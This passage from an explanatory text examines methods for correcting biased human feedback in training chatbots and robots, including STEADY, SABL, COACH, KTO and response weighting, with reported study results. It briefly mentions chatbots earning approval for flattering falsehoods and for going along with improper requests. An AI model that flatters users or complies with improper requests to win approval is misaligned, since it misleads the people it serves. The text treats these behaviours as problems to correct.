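This estimate is rough. With 100 planted errors, chance could easily move *f* by four points either way, which would put the result between 52% and 66%. The estimate is also accurate only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the chatbot's own. If they are more obvious and the rater approves only half of them, the estimate rises to 80%.

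Having several people rate the same answers is easier but reveals less. In the button-pressing experiment by Yu and colleagues, everyone in a group judged identical clips, so the large differences between their average scores must have come from the raters. Such a comparison shows which raters are more lenient than others, but it can't detect whether all of them are too generous by the same amount.

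### Changing how people give feedback

**Comparisons.** Asking which of two answers is better removes the effect of raters' general leniency but doesn't show whether either answer is good. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved in *KTO* that, under certain assumptions, two reward functions can predict the same comparisons and lead to the same best policy, yet imply different levels of satisfaction. A company that collects only comparisons can therefore improve its chatbot without learning whether its users are satisfied. It could also ask whether the better answer is good enough to use, but leniency would affect the replies.

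**Simpler scales.** In a study by Yu and colleagues, people gave steadier feedback with two buttons, "good" and "bad", than with a scale from 0 to 10, but their standards still shifted. When they rated the same 100 clips twice, those with two buttons repeated their own judgement 76% of the time. Those with the scale repeated their exact score only 25% of the time, although they came within two points 78% of the time. Between the two showings, 15 of the 45 people with buttons changed their pattern of ratings significantly, compared with 27 of the 45 with the scale.

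**Anchored scales.** Developers can describe what particular scores mean, for example that a 3 is for an answer that is correct but omits a step. This should help if raters understand the numbers differently, but it may not stop their standards from shifting. MacGlashan and colleagues gave trainers of a virtual dog a slider with labels such as "praise" and "scolding", yet the trainers' reactions to the same route still depended on how the dog had behaved before. Labels that described the dog's behaviour rather than the trainer's reaction might have worked better.

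*Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues) cites an experiment in which Thomaz and Breazeal gave trainers a button just for motivating the agent. Trainers then used the evaluation button less for encouragement, and the agent learned better.

A thumbs-down can mean that an answer was wrong or that the user disliked hearing the truth, and a written reason can show which. But training on reasons doesn't always help. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to replace chatbot answers that users had complained about, using either the original request alone or the request and the complaint. They then trained two small models on the new answers.

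| Model and source of complaints | MT-Bench, request only | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, request only | WildBench, with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.65 | 24.47 |
| Vicuna-7B, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 27.97 | 23.38 |
| Mistral-7B, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 48.97 | 41.47 |
| Mistral-7B, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.66 | 31.80 |

The complaints helped in three of four cases on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions with follow-ups, but hurt in all four on WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests. The researchers suggest one possible explanation, that complaints may train a model to guess at unstated wishes and so follow clear instructions less closely. Users wrote these complaints unprompted, so reasons that a company asks users to give might work differently.

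**Prompting silent users.** A company can ask a random sample of users whether they were satisfied, although Liu and colleagues warn that such questions can be disruptive. Suppose it asks 500 people and 300 reply, of whom 270 are satisfied. The share of satisfied users in the sample could be anywhere from 54% to 94%, depending on what the other 200 think. Asking more people doesn't narrow that range if the same proportion ignores the question, so the company learns most by getting replies from the people it has already asked.

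Using a varied pool of annotators weakens habits that belong to one group, such as dog trainers' preference for reward, but can't remove a habit that everyone shares. Suppose raters are too generous by 1 point on average, and individuals typically differ from that average by 2 points. Averaging the scores of 100 raters shrinks the error from individual differences to about 0.2 points, but the result is still about 1 point too high.

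### Estimating each rater's severity

A severity model estimates how harsh each rater is and adjusts for it. In the many-facet Rasch model (formula in the discussion of rating scales above), a rater's severity makes her less likely to give the higher of two neighbouring scores. Suppose an average rater is 2.7 times as likely to give an answer a 4 as a 3. The natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, so a rater whose severity is 1 unit higher is about equally likely to give either score. A 4 from her is therefore stronger evidence of quality than a 4 from the average rater.

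The software searches for the combination of answer qualities and rater severities that best predicts all the scores. Raters need to have some answers in common, but not every rater has to see every answer. If Ana and Ben share some answers, and Ben and Chloe share others, the software can compare Ana with Chloe through Ben.

This corrects lasting differences between raters. It doesn't remove leniency they all share, because the software must set a zero point and often uses the average rater. It also assumes that each rater is equally severe about everything, but the reviewers of AI agents described earlier were not. Developers can estimate a separate severity for each question or session, but they then need more shared answers. A taste for flattery is a separate problem because it raises the ratings of only some answers.

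*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* applies the Rasch model to language models that act as judges. This measures the judges, but it doesn't show whether a chatbot trained on the adjusted scores would be better.

### Rescaling one rater's scores

Yu and colleagues designed an algorithm called STEADY for a robot that learns from one person's scores. It doesn't need shared items, because it looks for two clusters in that person's own scores, one for behaviour she likes and one for behaviour she dislikes. It works as follows:

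1. Of the first 20 scores, it puts those above their average in a positive group and the rest in a negative group.
2. It adds each new score to whichever group leaves the two groups further apart.
3. It gives the score a weight. The weight is above 1 if the score is more extreme than its group's average, and lower if it lies on the side nearer the other group.
4. If a score could plausibly belong to either group, it moves an outlying score from one group to the other to reduce the overlap.

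The robot receives the weighted score as praise or criticism. If a rater uses only the numbers from 6 to 10, STEADY can treat her 6 as criticism, even though it is above the middle of the scale.

To test STEADY, the researchers trained a separate robot policy on each person's feedback and ran each policy ten times on the real robot. Each run could earn a reward from −50 to 14. Policies trained with STEADY averaged 5.12 points more than those trained on the same people's raw scores minus 5. They also averaged 4.22 points more than policies trained on good-or-bad clicks, though the clicks came from different people. STEADY beat the worst method by 6.07 points. That method treated a score as praise if it was above the average of recent scores and as criticism if it was below.

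STEADY corrects a shifted neutral point and uneven use of the scale, but it assumes that the rater has seen both good and bad behaviour. The test met that condition because three of the six recorded attempts succeeded and three failed. If a rater saw only excellent behaviour and scored it from 8 to 10, STEADY would still turn some of her praise into criticism. The original problem would remain, because the algorithm would treat high ratings as leniency when they could equally reflect good behaviour.

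### Learning what silence means

Many learning algorithms count praise as +1, criticism as −1 and silence as 0. In *Learning Something from Nothing*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues point out that this makes silence ambiguous. A 0 is better than a punishment but worse than a reward, so it is unclear whether the agent should repeat the action.

Loftin and colleagues developed an algorithm called SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning) that treats feedback as evidence about which action the trainer wants. For example, suppose a virtual dog can run in four directions, each with a 25% chance of being correct, and its trainer misjudges one action in ten. If she praises the dog for running left, the odds that left is correct rise ninefold, which brings the probability to 75%. The factor of nine depends only on her error rate, so her praise is equally strong evidence whether she praises correct moves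 often or seldom.

The trainer's silence is also evidence of whether an action was correct. If she is reward-focused, like the trainer in the earlier example who is silent after 18% of correct actions and 82% of wrong ones, her silence lowers the probability that the action was correct from 25% to 7%. If she is instead silent after 82% of correct actions and 18% of wrong ones, her silence raises that probability to 60%.

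SABL has to know the trainer's habits in advance. A second version, I-SABL, infers them from situations where her explicit feedback has already made the right action clear. It checks how often she was silent after right and wrong actions there, then uses the answer to interpret her silence elsewhere. For each situation, it chooses the action with the highest score:

score = α × (rewards − punishments) + β × silences

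The algorithm estimates α and β from the whole training record. β is positive if silence usually means approval and negative if it usually means disapproval. For the reward-focused trainer above, α would be about 2.2 and β about −1.5, so three silences would count against an action about as much as two punishments.

Loftin and colleagues used simulated trainers in a grid world to test how much a wrong assumption slows learning. The table shows the average number of steps the learner needed to identify the right behaviour.

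| Learner | Trainer mostly rewards | Trainer mostly punishes |
|---|---|---|
| SABL with the right assumption | 65 | 51 |
| I-SABL | 69 | 76 |
| SABL, ignoring silence | 153 | 191 |
| SABL with the opposite assumption | usually failed | usually failed |

I-SABL also did well with people. In the second volunteer study, where many participants had trained dogs, the virtual dog learned the whole task in 50% of sessions with I-SABL and 23% with a version of SABL that ignored silence. That version had reached 53% in the first study, while two algorithms that treated feedback as numbers reached 17% and 19%. Its advantage over them must have come from treating feedback as evidence, since it ignored silence.

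These algorithms correct for selective silence but not for praise that a trainer gives to bad behaviour out of politeness, because they assume she is as likely to misjudge a right action as a wrong one. They also ignore how strong the feedback is and don't allow for trainers changing their habits. One participant started by rewarding every correct move and later rewarded only some at random, so by the end her silence no longer meant that the dog was wrong.

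### Treating praise as advice

Policy shaping also treats feedback as evidence, but it combines the trainer's judgement with a reward from the task itself, such as a game score. It estimates the probability that an action is good as:

P(good) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

Here Δ is the number of times the trainer has praised that action in that situation minus the number of times she has criticised it, and *C* is the probability that a judgement is correct. With *C* = 0.7, a Δ of 1 gives a probability of 70%, and a Δ of 3 gives 93%. The algorithm multiplies this probability by the probability that it would have chosen the action from the game score alone, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

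Because the praise never counts as reward, the agent can't collect it by going round in circles. Praising everything still favours actions the trainer has already seen, because an action she has never judged stays at 50%. It also weakens the agent's preference for better-rated actions. If one action has a Δ of 1, another has 0, and the game score favours neither, the agent chooses the first 58% of the time. If the trainer praises both once more, that falls to 55%.

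Cederborg and colleagues tested policy shaping with 26 people who watched recordings of the video game Pac-Man. A simulated teacher that knew one winning strategy judged the same moves. The table shows the average score over 1,000 games of learning.

| Feedback | Board 2 | Board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People, no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
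| People told that silence means "good" | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means "bad" | 459 | 410 |

The simulated teacher did worse than the people because it criticised any move that differed from its own strategy, even if the move was another way to win. A company that uses an answer key to measure its raters' leniency could make a similar mistake, by counting a rater as lenient for approving a correct answer that isn't in the key.

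People were silent after about 30% of moves. The agent learned better when the software counted this silence as approval, even when people had been told it would mean disapproval. One possible reason is that people are silent when they are content. Cederborg and colleagues identify another possible reason. The recorded play was better than random, so calling every move good worked better than calling every move bad. Counting silence as approval could therefore have helped even if the silence meant nothing.

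### Letting the trainer set the baseline

COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built, starts from their finding that people judge an action against what the agent usually does. Most policy-gradient algorithms subtract a baseline from each reward. COACH assumes that the trainer has already done this in her head, so it uses her feedback directly:

change in policy = step size × feedback × trace

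The trace is a fading record of which changes would make the agent's recent actions more likely. It lets one button press apply to several earlier decisions. On the researchers' robot, COACH matched each press with the decision six steps earlier, to allow for the trainer's reaction time of about 0.2 seconds.

One of the researchers used COACH to train the robot in five behaviours, such as following a ball, each in under two minutes. TAMER, the system that learns to predict the trainer's reward, learned the three simpler behaviours but not the two that combined skills. It also unlearned behaviour after the trainer gave the robot many quick rewards for staying still near a ball, and later a single reward for doing the same. TAMER lowered its estimate of what staying still was worth, and the robot drove off. With COACH, any praise makes the action more likely. The demonstration had only one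 trainer, who knew how the algorithm worked, so it doesn't show how well COACH would work with ordinary users.

COACH suits a trainer whose standard rises as the agent improves, or who stops praising a behavior once the agent has learned it, but not one who is simply too generous, because it has no baseline of its own to remove the excess praise. Shah and colleagues also found that the original COACH can learn a poor policy if the trainer scores immediate results or just marks each action right or wrong, because it ignores the discount factor.

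Their version, E-COACH, multiplies each update by γ^*t*, so later feedback counts for less. They proved that it converges for both of those kinds of feedback and for feedback relative to the agent's usual behaviour, though it may be only to a local optimum or a point where learning stalls. In simulations on a ten-by-ten grid, it did well with all three. But the proof for right-or-wrong feedback assumes that an agent acting correctly keeps earning praise forever. If the praise stops at the goal, the agent may still earn more by going back and forth than by reaching it.

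### Learning from separate thumbs

KTO, or Kahneman–Tversky optimization, is the method here that developers have tried most widely on large language models. It learns from single answers marked good or bad, so it can use thumbs without arranging them in pairs. For each answer, it calculates how far training has raised the answer's probability:

r = log(probability now / probability in the starting model)

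It compares *r* with a reference point *z*, which estimates how far the model's answers have shifted in general. It then assigns each answer a value:

value of a good answer = λ_D × σ(β(r − z))

value of a bad answer = λ_U × σ(β(z − r))

Training adjusts the model to raise these values, making good answers more likely and bad ones less likely, relative to the general shift. σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry formula, and β sets how quickly the values level off. The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much each good example and each bad example counts, respectively.

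Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weighting examples so that the good ones have 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones. If a chatbot has received 900 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down, and each thumbs-up has a weight of 1, each thumbs-down should have a weight of 6 to 9.

This weighting corrects for unequal numbers of thumbs-up and thumbs-down, but not for raters who approve bad answers. The two raters at the start of this section both gave 90 thumbs-up and 10 thumbs-down, so KTO would use the same weights for both. Yet a third of the answers that the lenient rater approved were bad, and KTO would train the model to produce more answers like them.

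The main test of imbalance has the same limit. The researchers discarded 90% of the good examples before training Llama-7B and increased the weight of the rest to 13.33. The model still did better than one trained with DPO on the full set of pairs. But they chose which examples to discard at random, whereas real users decide which answers to rate. They also removed praise, so the test resembles a shortage of praise more than a shortage of criticism.

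KTO is named after the two psychologists who introduced loss aversion, but by default it weights good and bad examples equally. When the researchers halved the weight on good examples, so that bad ones counted twice as much, the model's score on a set of hard reasoning tasks fell from 52.6 to 30.5. Doubling the weight on good examples lowered the score to 45.3. On most tests, they found that weighting good examples slightly more than bad ones worked best.

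KTO also handles disagreement between raters differently from DPO. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A and 40% prefer B. With β = 0.1, DPO's best policy still gives B more often if the starting model was over 58 times as likely to give B as A. If the split is 55 to 45, a factor of about 7.4 is enough. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that, with equal weights, KTO's update moves the model towards the majority's choice in such cases. This protects against stray clicks, but if the majority is biased, the model moves towards its biased choice.

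Results with feedback from real conversations are less encouraging. Liu and colleagues used KTO to train models on the praise and complaints that their software found in chat logs.

| Model and source of feedback | MT-Bench before | MT-Bench after | WildBench before | WildBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, LMSYS | 6.09 | 6.09 | 26.0 | 21.3 |
| Vicuna-7B, WildChat | 6.09 | 6.15 | 26.0 | 24.3 |
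| Mistral-7B, LMSYS | 3.09 | 3.88 | −19.0 | −18.8 |
| Mistral-7B, WildChat | 3.09 | 5.08 | −19.0 | 11.7 |

Mistral improved, especially with feedback from WildChat, but Vicuna hardly changed on the easier test and got worse on the harder one. Reweighting does not fix two problems with the feedback: the software often misidentified it, and some of the praise rewarded the chatbot for going along with improper requests.

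Other recent work has extended KTO to new kinds of model. *MR-Align* (2025) adapts it to make reasoning models more factual and describes it as robust to unequal numbers of good and bad examples. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2026) reports adjusted win rates of 65.9% and 62.3% on two datasets for a diffusion language model, a type that doesn't have to write text from left to right. These results support KTO as a training method, but neither tests whether it can undo leniency.

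Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* reports that some developers have used KTO with only praise or only criticism. It recommends a conservative learning rate when training only on rejected answers, which fits the instability other researchers found when they trained models only on failures.

### Weighting by the chance of a response

If some users are more likely than others to respond, a company can give each response a weight of 1 divided by its chance of occurring. In the earlier example, 1% of satisfied users clicked thumbs-up and 5% of dissatisfied users clicked thumbs-down, which produced 90 positive clicks and 50 negative. Each positive click therefore stands for 100 users and each negative click for 20:

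90 × 100 = 9,000 satisfied users

50 × 20 = 1,000 dissatisfied users

This recovers the true satisfaction rate of 90%, although only 64% of the clicks were positive. It corrects for satisfied users clicking less often, but not for any skew in the judgements themselves, so a user who gives a thumbs-up to a flattering falsehood still counts as satisfied.

The company can't work out the response rates from the clicks alone. If it wrongly believed that 2% of dissatisfied users clicked, it would count each negative click as 50 people and the estimate would fall to 78%. It could measure the rates by surveying a random sample of users and checking which of them had clicked, provided that enough people answered.

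Weighting is also less precise when users rarely respond. In their work on reward models for language models, Wang and colleagues consider signals such as copying, and their correction requires knowing how often users copy each kind of answer they like. In the invented example based on their formula, users copied only one in twenty of the casual replies they liked, so each copy would have a weight of 20. Among 1,000 casual replies, about 40 would be copied, and the estimated approval rate would have a standard error of about 12 percentage points. For factual answers, which users copied half the time when they liked them, the standard error would be about 3 points. If users never respond to a certain kind of good answer, there are no responses to weight, so this method can't correct the skew. Useful but dull replies may almost never receive Meta's heart reactions.

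### Skews worth keeping

Praise that looks undeserved may be a good way to teach. In an experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues, a trainer taught a robot to drive to a cylinder by first rewarding it for following a pink ball. The trainer then used the ball to lead the robot to the cylinder and rewarded it for arriving. The early praise was too generous by the standard of the final task, which didn't involve following a ball. But if software had corrected the scores to match that task, it would have removed the praise that taught the robot to follow the ball, and the trainer could not have used the ball to lead it to the cylinder.

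Raters can also be harsher because more is at stake. Suppose they take 10 points off a medical answer for a wrong dose but only 1 point off an answer about films for a wrong release date. A correction that made both groups of ratings equally severe would teach the chatbot that the two mistakes matter equally. Ethayarajh and colleagues make a similar exception to their own rule for weights, suggesting that bad examples may need more total weight than good ones in tasks such as preventing toxic language, where avoiding the worst outcomes matters most.

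Correction is riskiest when people rate answers to their own questions. If Welsh speakers give a chatbot lower scores than English speakers do, a correction for rater severity could treat them as harsh raters and raise their scores. But the chatbot may write worse Welsh than English, and the correction would then hide that fault from its developer. The developer could check by asking bilingual raters to judge answers in both languages. If they also score the Welsh answers lower, the developer should leave the users' ratings uncorrected and improve the chatbot's Welsh.
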